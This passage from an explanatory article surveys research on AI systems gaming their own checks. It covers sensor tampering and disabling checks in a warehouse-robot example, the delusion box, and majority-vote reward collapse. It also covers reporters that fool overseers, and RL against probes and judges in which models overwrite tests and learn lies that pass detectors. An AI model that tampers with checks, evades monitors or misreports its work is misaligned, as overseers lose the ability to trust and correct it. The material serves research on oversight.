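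Both changes in each row use the same path, so the diagram doesn't distinguish them. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

A designer can remove some of these paths, for example by storing the threshold in memory that the robot can't write to. The robot then has no way to change the threshold, just as the chess program has no way to make its opponent resign. But a diagram includes only the paths that its author thought of. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Other designs try to remove the agent's incentive to use such paths, for example by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs.

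### When the agent needs the same sensors

The agent's own need for accurate sensors, mentioned earlier, also appears in the diagram. An observation affects the reward directly and also through the agent's next action:

$$O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}$$

The path through the next action discourages tampering only while the agent and the reward function share sensors. Everitt and colleagues point out that this restraint disappears if the reward function has its own sensors, because the agent can disable them without impairing its own observations.

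Designers therefore face a trade-off in choosing sensors for the check. A floor scale on a separate circuit is valuable because the robot may be unable to reach it. But if the robot can reach it and doesn't use its readings, it loses nothing by jamming the scale except the effort. Cameras that the robot also uses are easier for it to reach, but it loses more by spoiling them.

The restraint also depends on the robot still having work to do. If photographs in front of the cameras earn full reward at every future step, the robot has little use for an accurate view of the warehouse.

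### When faking pays

Becker assumes in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. The same comparison applies to an agent that maximises expected reward.

Suppose honest work succeeds with probability $p$ and pays 1 when it does, so its expected reward is $p$. Faking pays 1 if the check misses it. If the check catches it, which happens with probability $d$, the agent loses that 1 and pays a fine of $\lambda$. Faking is worse than honest work when

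$$(1 - d) - \lambda d < p$$

which rearranges to

$$d > \frac{1-p}{1+\lambda}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1$, the check has to catch more than 20% of fakes. For a harder task with $p = 0.1$, the check has to catch more than 45%. An agent therefore has most reason to fake the tasks it is worst at, which may also be the hardest for people to inspect.

The penalty in the warehouse example is more lenient than a gate, because a robot that fails the check still keeps the reward for the delivery. A robot caught faking a delivery earns $1 - \lambda$ under the penalty and 0 under a gate, so the condition becomes $d > (1-p)/\lambda$ instead of $d > 1 - p$.

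| What happens to a caught fake | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 1, pays 0.4 | no rate is enough | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |
| Loses the 1 (gate) | above 40% | above 90% | no rate is enough |
| Loses the 1, pays 1 | above 20% | above 45% | above 50% |

Under a constraint, faking is forbidden whenever the agent expects a chance of failure greater than $\delta$, however hard the honest task is.

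The last column matters because $p$ is the chance of success at the moment the agent chooses. A robot may set out with a 60% chance of delivering a crate and then find that the crate is missing. From then on, honest work earns nothing, while faking the delivery earns a net reward of 0.6 even if the robot is certain to be caught, because the penalty is only 0.4. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) note the same problem in training coding agents in *HACKTRACE*. With a penalty weight of 0.5, 81% of passing solutions were cheats, compared with 3% with a weight of 10.

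**False alarms** make honest work less attractive. Suppose that an honest agent fails the check with probability $\alpha$, and then also loses its reward and pays the fine. Its expected reward falls to $(1-\alpha)p - \alpha\lambda$, and the condition for deterring a fake becomes

$$d > \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1-p}{1+\lambda}$$

The video detector that Parameshwaran and colleagues tested gave false alarms in 20% of normal episodes. At that rate, with $\lambda = 1$, the check has to catch more than 36% of fakes when $p = 0.6$, and more than 56% when $p = 0.1$, for honest work to have a higher expected reward than faking. When $p = 0.1$, honest work has an expected reward of −0.12, so a robot would do better to stay idle if that let it avoid the check.

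If there are no false alarms, a large fine can make up for weak detection. With $p = 0.1$, a fine of 20 deters a fake that the check catches only 5% of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 20%, no fine can deter that fake, because honest robots would be fined four times as often as dishonest ones. A fine can deter faking only if the detection rate $d$ exceeds the false-alarm rate $\alpha$.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) studies the same trade-off for a state that might violate an arms control treaty. When the inspector can only choose between verifying at a fixed false-alarm rate and not verifying, full compliance is never the stable outcome. If the inspector instead always verifies and credibly announces the false-alarm rate in advance, the state's best response is to comply once that rate is high enough, because accepting more false alarms improves detection.

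A designer who sets a check's threshold before training makes a similar commitment. Suppose the robot could earn the reward for a badly placed crate by shifting one camera's reading by 0.5 m, and the check is a single comparison with the other camera. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the check catches this 70% of the time, well above the roughly 20% needed to deter it when $p = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1$. With a threshold of five, the check catches it only 7% of the time, and tampering has the higher expected reward. Raising the threshold to eliminate false alarms can therefore bring back the tampering the check was meant to prevent.

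### When the agent can lower the chance of detection

So far $d$ has been fixed, but an agent can often change it, most simply by faking a smaller shift. If a shift of 0.3 m is enough to earn the reward, the tighter threshold catches it only 19% of the time, and the expected reward from faking is 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 from honest work.

The agent may also be able to disable the check. Suppose this costs $c$ in effort or lost time and reduces $d$ to zero. Faking then earns $1 - c$, so it beats honest work whenever

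$$c < 1 - p$$

However large a designer makes the fine $\lambda$, it won't deter an agent that can easily prevent the check from ever imposing it. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues observe that once an agent has replaced its entire reward function, the original cannot punish the agent.

With false alarms, a larger fine makes things worse, because disabling the check also frees the agent from fines it doesn't deserve. The condition becomes

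$$c < 1 - p + \alpha(p + \lambda)$$

With $p = 0.6$ and false alarms at 20%, disabling the check is worth up to 0.72 per delivery when the fine is 1 and up to 2.52 when the fine is 10. If the change lasts for 1,000 deliveries, the agent can give up 1,000 times as much reward to make it and still gain overall. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an extreme version of this result, in which an agent that can rewire its reward to a fixed value well above anything it could earn legitimately does better by rewiring it than by any honest course of action.

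A designer therefore gains more from making the check hard for the agent to tamper with than from making the penalty large. This also means the check is most useful against an agent that can fake a sensor reading but can't tamper with the check.

The arithmetic applies to an agent that weighs its chances, and current language models don't always behave like one. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so that an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In half the episodes, they added a note that a human auditor would review every file change. The note had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing, and three of the five models cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes overall. In a follow-up, one sentence stating that the specification took priority over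 the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes. The note about the auditor mentioned no penalty, so its lack of effect is weak evidence about agents trained with a penalty. But the follow-up suggests that some of the cheating came from confusion about which instruction to follow, which a larger penalty would not address directly.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau study what an agent would do if it could tamper with its observations without penalty or detection. They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which turns the world's real output into what the agent observes. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. They consider four idealised agents that learn about their world and differ in what they value.

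The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 every time. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that there is a box, and $\bar{r}$ the reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

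$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work pays 0.6 on average, it needs to be about 71% sure.

The goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. It can't learn about the world outside the box from observations it has written itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that it won't keep using the box.

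Of the four agents, the prediction-seeking agent, which feeds itself a predictable sequence in the earlier example, is the closest to a robot whose reward depends on its residuals. Any real observation might cause an error, and the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than learning how the whole world works. It therefore turns to the box before it has learned to predict the world.

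The prediction-seeking agent ends up worse off than the reinforcement learning agent in one respect, because it has to replace all of its observations and so becomes blind. The reinforcement learning agent needs to change only the reward it observes and can still see the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code, so the agent must avoid threats to keep earning utility. But to watch for threats, it has to receive observations it may fail to predict. They call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent would still find the delusion box appealing.

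A warehouse robot with a predictor check also earns reward for crates, so a blank feed would earn it nothing, despite being easy to predict. But with a delusion box, the robot could show itself a crate in the loading bay at every step, which would earn full reward and pass the check. The check could even give the robot more reason to use the box, because real warehouse work causes surprises and false alarms that the box's feed would avoid.

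Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments rather than strict proofs, and their agents have unlimited computing power. No warehouse robot has a perfect, effortless way to rewrite its senses. The closest it has is two photographs and some sandbags, which take effort to set up and may fall over. The delusion box shows what a better optimiser would tend to do, but it doesn't show how far a particular robot would get.

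An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can earn that reward by making its predictions come true. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answers are correct. If people trust the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and cause the bankruptcy. Because its answers can affect the outcomes that determine its reward, the system may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers. A robot could reduce its residuals in a similar way by driving slowly, keeping to familiar aisles and leaving awkward crates where they are. Its sensors and predictor would still be sound, and it would pass every check.

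## Rewarding a system for agreeing with itself

The warehouse robot had to deliver crates as well as pass a check, but researchers have trained language models with a reward that depends only on whether the model's outputs agree with one another. These experiments show how a consistency check affects a system when no other part of its objective depends on the outside world.

### Majority-vote reward

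Developers normally need the right answers to train a model on maths problems by reinforcement learning. Majority-vote reward works without them. The model answers the same question many times, a program finds the most common final answer, and each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.

This is meant to work because a vote is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. A vote among ten samples, with ties broken at random, picks the right answer 73% of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that training will help as long as the vote is more accurate than single answers. But the two become equally accurate once the model always gives the same answer. On questions the model usually gets wrong, the vote is less accurate from the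 start. If the model in the example gave the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote would pick it 27% of the time.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with this reward and compared the results with training on the right answers. At first, majority voting did as well or better on three benchmarks, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried many settings and five rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence, and performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. With the most stable one, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

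### Why the first majority wins

The objective He and colleagues analyse pays the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its previous version. If the current majority answer has probability $p$, the best possible update raises it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real training step goes only part of the way.

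The proof of collapse assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update makes that answer more likely. Its probability then rises towards 1, while the combined probability of all other answers shrinks geometrically. The proof doesn't use the correct answer, so it applies whether the majority is right or wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. It answers 12 six times and 15, the correct answer, four times. If each sample that matches the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, training makes 12 more likely. With $\beta = 1$ and full updates, the share of wrong answers rises from 60% to 80%, 92%, 97% and then 99% over four rounds. Average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.99 while accuracy falls from 40% to 1%.

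The first assumption can fail in a small vote. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, ten fresh samples produce a majority for the right answer in 17% of votes and a tie in 20%, so a lucky run early in training could reverse the outcome. A larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and with 100 samples the right answer wins less than 2% of votes.

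He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confident output. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Training on one question also affects the model's answers to others, because the same network produces them all. Sometimes this helps. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where its favoured answer was mostly wrong, it began to solve two other problems it had failed before. But the model can also learn to give the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could earn full reward by answering 0 to every maths problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that did this on science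 questions. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 g of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its samples agreed.

This failure is worse than the 6-to-4 example because the model could work out the right answer but had learned not to give it. It is the language-model equivalent of the idle robot whose sensor readings match because they all detect nothing.

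One possible remedy is to also vote on a rephrased version of each question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the vote stayed stable with this method but dropped sharply with ordinary majority voting. However, a system that answered 0 to both versions would still get full reward, so rephrasing makes the shortcut harder to find but doesn't reduce its reward. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have still not settled when training without labels works.

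### Keeping the minority answer available

Another remedy is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied how strong such a term must be. In their simplest case, each sample earns the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength $c$ pulls the model towards equal probabilities for all $n$ possible answers. There are three regimes:

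- When $c$ is below $1/n$, the model almost always settles on the answer that was most likely at the start.
- When $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, it ends up giving every answer the same probability.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

With ten possible answers, a model that starts close to equal probabilities needs a $c$ only slightly above 0.1 to avoid collapse. If one answer already has half the probability and the others share the rest equally, the model needs a $c$ above about 0.28. Preventing collapse therefore takes a smaller $c$ early in training.

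In practice, a designer might instead add a bonus for rare answers. If $N_a$ of $G$ samples give answer $a$, each of them receives an extra $-c_b \log(N_a/G)$. Near collapse, $G - 1$ samples give the leading answer and one gives another. The odd one out earns more than the rest when

$$c_b \log G > 1 + c_b \log\frac{G}{G-1}$$

which simplifies to $c_b > 1/\log(G-1)$. For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.514.

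The threshold also depends on when the designer adds the bonus. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In a nearly unanimous group of eight, that deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the advantage of agreeing with the majority. A bonus added before the division also triples, but one added afterwards has to be about three times larger to have the same effect near collapse.

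Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They used groups of eight and a bonus of 0.6. After 200 steps, at most 2% of the problems they measured had collapsed onto one answer when the bonus was applied before the division, compared with 62% to 77% when it was applied afterwards, which was about the same as with no bonus.

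Preventing collapse kept more right answers among the samples but made a single answer less accurate. At least one of 32 samples was right for 71% of problems with the bonus, compared with 56% without it. A single sample was right 37% of the time with the bonus and 48% without it. A separate model that chose one of the 32 samples was right 57% of the time with the bonus and 53% without it. When it chose from the untrained model's samples, it was right 60% of the time.

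Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a model of a single question, that a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change their order. In the 6-to-4 example, such a bonus can keep 15 among the samples, but 12 stays ahead. To reverse the order, training needs information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as the output of a program that checks the working.

### Fixing the target in advance

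Majority-vote reward lets the model change the standard it is trained against. If its answers drift towards 0, the majority answer does too. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (Ni, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by computing the consensus before reinforcement learning began and keeping it fixed.

Their model answers visual questions by generating a video, such as one in which a described object turns red or a marker moves through a maze. With a moving target, the model could learn to produce empty outlines every time, which would agree perfectly with one another. A fixed target discourages this because an empty outline gets no reward if the earlier consensus contained an object.

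The researchers first trained the model to imitate the consensus of ten videos. They then computed a new consensus from the improved model, kept it fixed, and rewarded the model for matching it.

| Task | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object (accuracy) | 48.4% | 78.2% | 99.1% |
| Solving mazes (valid routes) | 59.1% | 66.1% | 95.6% |
| Outlining an object (overlap, from 0 to 1) | 0.402 | 0.473 | 0.582 |

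In the search task, the consensus was worth learning because it filtered out the model's false marks. Before training, the model marked a spot in almost every image, even when the object was absent. But the false marks landed in different places in each video, so nine of the ten videos rarely marked the same spot. Ni and colleagues treated this disagreement as a sign that the object was absent, and the vote alone reached 98.7% accuracy.

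A fixed target would not help if the errors were all the same. For mazes, the researchers discarded any route that fewer than nine of ten videos followed, which would exclude a 6-to-4 split. But as with the shared camera error, a wrong route that nine videos followed would pass the filter, and training would then teach it.

### Matching a model's statements to its behaviour

A model's outputs can also disagree when it describes itself inaccurately. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that states it will not respond to requests invoking discrimination, then complies with one. The paper's method rewards the model when its statements match its behaviour.

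For each pair of prompts, the model produces an explanation $e$ of how it handles a kind of request and, separately, a response $b$ to one such request. A scoring function $\phi(e, b)$ gives a high score when the explanation correctly predicts the response. Training maximises the average score, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much it updates explanations versus behaviour, from only explanations at $\lambda = 0$ to only behaviour at $\lambda = 1$.

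The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. The researchers taught a model to generate flips for every coin but told it the probabilities for only 50. They then used explanation training on 40 of the others, rewarding the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and negative when the stated probabilities do worse than always guessing the average. On those 40 coins, $R^2$ rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the remaining ten, it reached 0.64, about the same as for a model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins.

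The second experiment was about refusals. A panel of language-model judges scored whether each response followed the model's stated rule. To test the rules, the researchers had another model use them to write requests that the trained model should refuse, then counted how often it refused.

| What training could change | Predicted refusals that occurred | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
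| Nothing (untrained) | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 92% | slightly below 15% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | 62% | 0.5% |

Behaviour training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Matching the stated rule may not have caused all of the training's benefits, because a comparison model whose judge scored responses without seeing any rule did slightly better on the refusal predictions.

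### Which side is allowed to move

Suppose a model states that it refuses every request for a phishing email but actually refuses 70% of them. Explanation training can remove the mismatch by changing the statement to 70%, and behaviour training can remove it by raising refusals to 100%. If training changes both by the same amount, they end at 85%. All three resulting models pass the check, but after release the first would comply with 30% of phishing requests, the second with none and the third with 15%.

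Whether to correct the statements or the behaviour depends on which one people already have reason to trust. In the coin experiment, the flips came from training data, so it made sense to correct the statements. For refusals, a developer who approves of the stated rule would want the behaviour to change, while an auditor would want an accurate description of the behaviour, good or bad. The score cannot be used to decide which to change. The robot with the dusty lens has the same problem, since its residual disappears whether it cleans the camera or trains the predictor to expect a dirty lens.

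When one network produces both explanations and behaviour, it is difficult to train one without changing the other. Pres and colleagues penalised changes in behaviour, but training the explanations still reduced harmful responses a little.

Fixing one side doesn't prevent vague statements either. The researchers found that models often collapsed towards claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in all situations, which fits almost any behaviour and predicts very little. A model could also claim to refuse everything and then do so. The researchers countered these shortcuts by asking for specific conditions in each rule, choosing judges with conflicting ethical views and rewarding the model for engaging with requests. These measures helped because they added requirements beyond agreement.

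The training data also have to include cases on both sides of a rule. A second model, Qwen3-8B, complied with so many requests that there were almost no refusals to compare with its rules.

### The argument for consistency training

Several of the same researchers make a general case in a position paper. Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers can't see some failures by scoring one answer at a time. A flattering answer may look reasonable until someone asks the same question with the opposite opinion and the model agrees with that too. They propose scoring groups of related answers together:

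$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\right]$$

Here the $x$'s are related prompts, the $y$'s are the model's answers, and $\phi$ is, for example, 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. A designer can impose this score as a constraint or add it to the ordinary objective with a weight, which is the penalty wiring from the warehouse example.

The position paper's main practical argument is that recognising an inconsistency is easier than writing the right answer. A person may not know the answer to a hard question but can still see that two replies contradict each other. This argument is persuasive for finding errors but weaker for training, because the model can remove a contradiction by making both replies wrong in the same way. The paper accepts that consistency training has such degenerate solutions and recommends combining it with training for helpfulness,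 or limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. It also concedes that consistency could make a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context.

A more serious objection is that a model might become consistent by adopting a coherent but deceptive policy, such as appearing aligned whenever people are watching. Training it to be consistent about itself might even lead it to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests. The position paper replies that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report its deceptive intent, and that deception is harder to sustain across a wide enough range of prompts. This reply depends on training covering the situations in which the model would deceive. The *Self-CTRL* experiments give some reason to doubt that it will, because the method learns only from behaviour that appears in training and may miss rare behaviour.

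Experiments also give reason not to treat consistency as a general safety measure. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models various faults, then trained them for consistency. The training suppressed some faults, including reward hacking, but strengthened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They conclude that the result depends on which behaviours stay stable when training changes the prompts.

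Sycophancy is also the position paper's leading example of a fault that consistency training could fix. The two claims are compatible because the effect depends on how the paired prompts differ. A sycophantic model contradicts itself and loses reward if the prompts express opposite opinions, but it passes if they differ only in wording, because it flatters the user both times. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. Their models had artificial faults, so the effect may differ in models whose faults arose naturally.

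### Rewarding a truthful reporter

Many entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest on the vault problem proposed rewarding the reporter for some property that should distinguish telling the truth from imitating a person watching the footage.

One proposal was to train several reporters and keep those that agree. This has the same weakness as majority voting. If imitating a person is easier to learn than reporting the truth, most of the reporters will be imitators, and they will agree with one another.

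Other entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the situation, because a truthful reporter gives different answers when the diamond is safe and when a thief has faked the footage, whereas an imitator gives the same answer in both cases. But an imitator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider plausible, so its answers would vary without depending on what had actually happened.

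A stronger proposal rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers shouldn't help, but the reporter could encode useful information in its choice of words. If designers remove that freedom, it could encode the information in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Designers can exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but where tampering is possible, the footage always leaves some relevant questions unsettled.

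Another group of proposals limits what the reporter can see. An imitator needs to know what the cameras show, while a truthful reporter needs the predictor's conclusions about the room, so a penalty for using too much of the predictor's state might favour the truthful reporter. But predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what happened. Restricting the reporter to a fixed part of the state doesn't solve this, because the predictor may store the same kind of fact in a different place each time.

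Demski's entry tests whether the reporter's answers fit together after a change. Designers make the smallest edit to the predictor's state that changes one answer, rerun the later calculations and ask a person whether the other answers now make sense. An imitator could defeat the test by monitoring one small part of the state. It would imitate a person as usual unless someone had edited that part, in which case it would treat the edit as a coded description of an imaginary situation and invent answers to match. The search would choose this edit because it is so small, and the invented answers would pass every consistency test.

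Another approach starts with a simple predictor, so that telling the truth may be the reporter's easiest strategy, and gradually adapts the reporter as the predictor becomes more capable. This could fail if the predictor develops an entirely new way of representing the world. The reporter would then need a new translation, and imitating a person might again be easier to learn than translating.

Some of these counterexamples may be impractical. For example, one entry compresses the predictor's state so that the reporter can answer questions but can't reconstruct the footage. In the counterexample, the compressor calculates what a person would believe and stores that instead of the truth. The simplest way to do this is to list every possible world, which the organisers acknowledge may not be feasible. They expect a real compressor would store the truth in some places and a person's beliefs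 in others.

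## Training with a penalty when a detector fires

Other experiments with language models are more like the warehouse case, because the model has a task to do as well as a check to pass. Researchers reward the model for doing the task and reduce the reward when a detector flags an answer as cheating or lying. They also know which answers actually involved cheating or lying, so they can tell whether the model became honest or only learned to pass the check.

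### From a score to a reward

Most of these experiments use one of two kinds of detector. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. A judge is a second language model that reads the finished answer. Both score the answer between 0 and 1, and a designer can use that score directly or apply a threshold to get a pass or fail. The simplest way to use the score in training is the penalty wiring, which subtracts a constant $\lambda$ times the score from the reward.

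GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these studies, has the model answer each question several times, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A cheat that the detector catches can therefore still become more common if the model's other answers to that question score even lower.

A probe resembles a self-integrity check because it tests the model using the model's own internal states, which training can change. But a probe recognises patterns learned from examples rather than comparing two measurements of the same quantity, so nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate from known sensor noise. The model also has no access to the detector, so it can't widen the threshold or record a false pass, as the robot might. These experiments are an easy test for the proposal in this respect, because they show only whether a system will game a check that it can't tamper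 with.

If some of the model's cheats go undetected and get more reward than its other answers, training makes those cheats more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't plan anything or know that the detector exists.

### Three tasks with loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared many ways of using a detector in training. They built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to cheat without any prompt encouraging it.

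| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Passing the tests | The model can overwrite the tests |
| Medical questions | Agreeing with a doctor's answer, or half as much for agreeing with the patient's wrong guess | Flattering the patient |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Inventing details |

They repeated each run with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. A coding run lasted 400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems. They counted the run as cheating if cheats came to outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half the untrained model's share.

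The researchers trained their first probe on examples of misbehaviour from other tasks. They gave their judge, a much larger Qwen model, a general description of cheating but no hint about the loophole. When they subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the detector fired, the models still cheated in most runs. Models trained against the judge ended up slightly better at coding than before training, and those trained against the probe ended up slightly worse. Both groups were much worse at coding than a model trained without the loophole.

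When the penalty came from the probe, the model first moved towards cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also shifted, so the probe gave a cheat a lower score than it would have given the same text using the untrained model's activations. An ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause this shift, even without backpropagating through the probe. When the penalty came from the judge, the model changed how it presented its cheats, and the judge missed more of them.

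### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Wong and colleagues tested whether the detectors were simply too inaccurate. They made artificial detectors by randomly flipping the true label in a fixed share of answers. Artificial detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones with the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at producing a model that could code.

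For the 90% detector, Wong and colleagues give an expected reward of 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. Both figures follow from the rewards in the coding task, which pays 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, if the penalty is 3. A cheat earns 3.5 and incurs the penalty nine times in ten. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the point when cheating breaks out, and one in ten triggers a false alarm:

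$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{trying: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

This is the deterrence comparison from the warehouse with different numbers. Cheating and trying are worth the same when the detector is 82.5% accurate. With the 70% detector, cheating is worth 1.4 and trying 0.65, so by this arithmetic the penalty shouldn't deter cheating. Yet the 70% detector did no worse than the real detectors.

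The real detectors did badly because they consistently missed the same kinds of cheat. Suppose a detector always catches one kind of cheat, which makes up 90% of a model's early cheats, and never catches the rest. The caught kind earns 0.5 and the missed kind earns 3.5, so training makes the missed kind more common until the detector catches almost nothing. A random detector also catches 90% at first, but every kind of cheat then earns 0.8 on average, so training doesn't favor one kind over another.

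Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, provide an even clearer example. Their dataset has 65,000 conversations, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. They trained a probe on 5% of the conversations and used it to flag lies while simulated labellers chose between the replies in the rest. The labellers' preferences correspond to a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the probe caught every kind of lie with the same probability $d$, a lie would earn on average

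$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d$$

Telling the truth would then be the better choice whenever $d$ was above one third. In practice, a model trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of its answers when the probe's detection rate was below about 70% to 75%. With a detection rate of 57%, it lied 93% of the time, and nearly all its lies passed the probe. With a rate of 95%, it lied 8% of the time.

### When training led to honesty

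Besides the detection rate, the results depended on a term, usually included in GRPO, that pulls the model back towards its version before this training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, that earlier version was mostly honest. With a detection rate of about 68%, a strong pull brought lying close to zero, but with a weak pull the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a detection rate of about 91%, the strength of the pull made much less difference.

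The training method also had a large effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies, not on replies the model generates during training. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO teaches the model the labellers' overall preference for lies but gives it little information about which lies get past the detector. GRPO provides that information directly, because it scores several of the model's own replies to each question.

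Some of the honesty may have depended on an inaccurate reward model, the network that Cundy and Gleave had trained to predict the labellers' preferences. GRPO used this network's predictions instead of the labels themselves. When the detection rate was high, undetected lies were rare in the training data, and the reward model apparently didn't learn to give them high rewards. A more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so a detection rate that works for a small model might be too low for a large one.

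They recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and training methods that explore less, such as DPO. They also recommend keeping a second detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. Their evidence comes from one dataset with simulated labellers, and they expect the exact thresholds to differ elsewhere.

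### How large the penalty has to be

A small penalty can leave a detected cheat with a higher reward than an honest failure, as it did for the robot whose crate was missing. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus $\lambda$ times the detector's score. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a cheat that passes those tests still earns 0.5 when its detector score is 1. If all the honest attempts at a problem fail, the cheat has the highest reward in the group, so GRPO makes it more common.

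With $\lambda = 1$, a cheat gets at least as much reward as an honest failure, and more if the detector scores the cheat below 1. With $\lambda = 10$, the cheat gets less reward if the detector scores it more than 0.1 above the honest failure.

The table shows the share of passing solutions that were cheats, measured on new problems over 120 steps of training. Some of the training problems had faulty tests that only a cheat could pass. One detector read the model's activations as it wrote the code. The other read its activations during an extra step in which it processed a question about whether it had been truthful.

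| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Reward for a fully detected cheat | Cheats, detector reading the coding activations | Cheats, detector using the truthfulness question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 4% |

The best result came from an improved version of the first detector, used with $\lambda = 10$ on problems whose tests were all correct. Only 1.5% of passing solutions were cheats, compared with 85% without a penalty. The share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 8% to 31%, although only 19% of attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests.

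With $\lambda = 1$, cheating had fallen to zero by steps 260 to 360 with the detector that read the coding activations, but had risen to 51% with the other detector. When a detected cheat and an honest failure earn almost the same reward, small differences between detectors can determine whether the model learns to cheat.

The prompts explicitly permitted shortcuts, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. With a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut.

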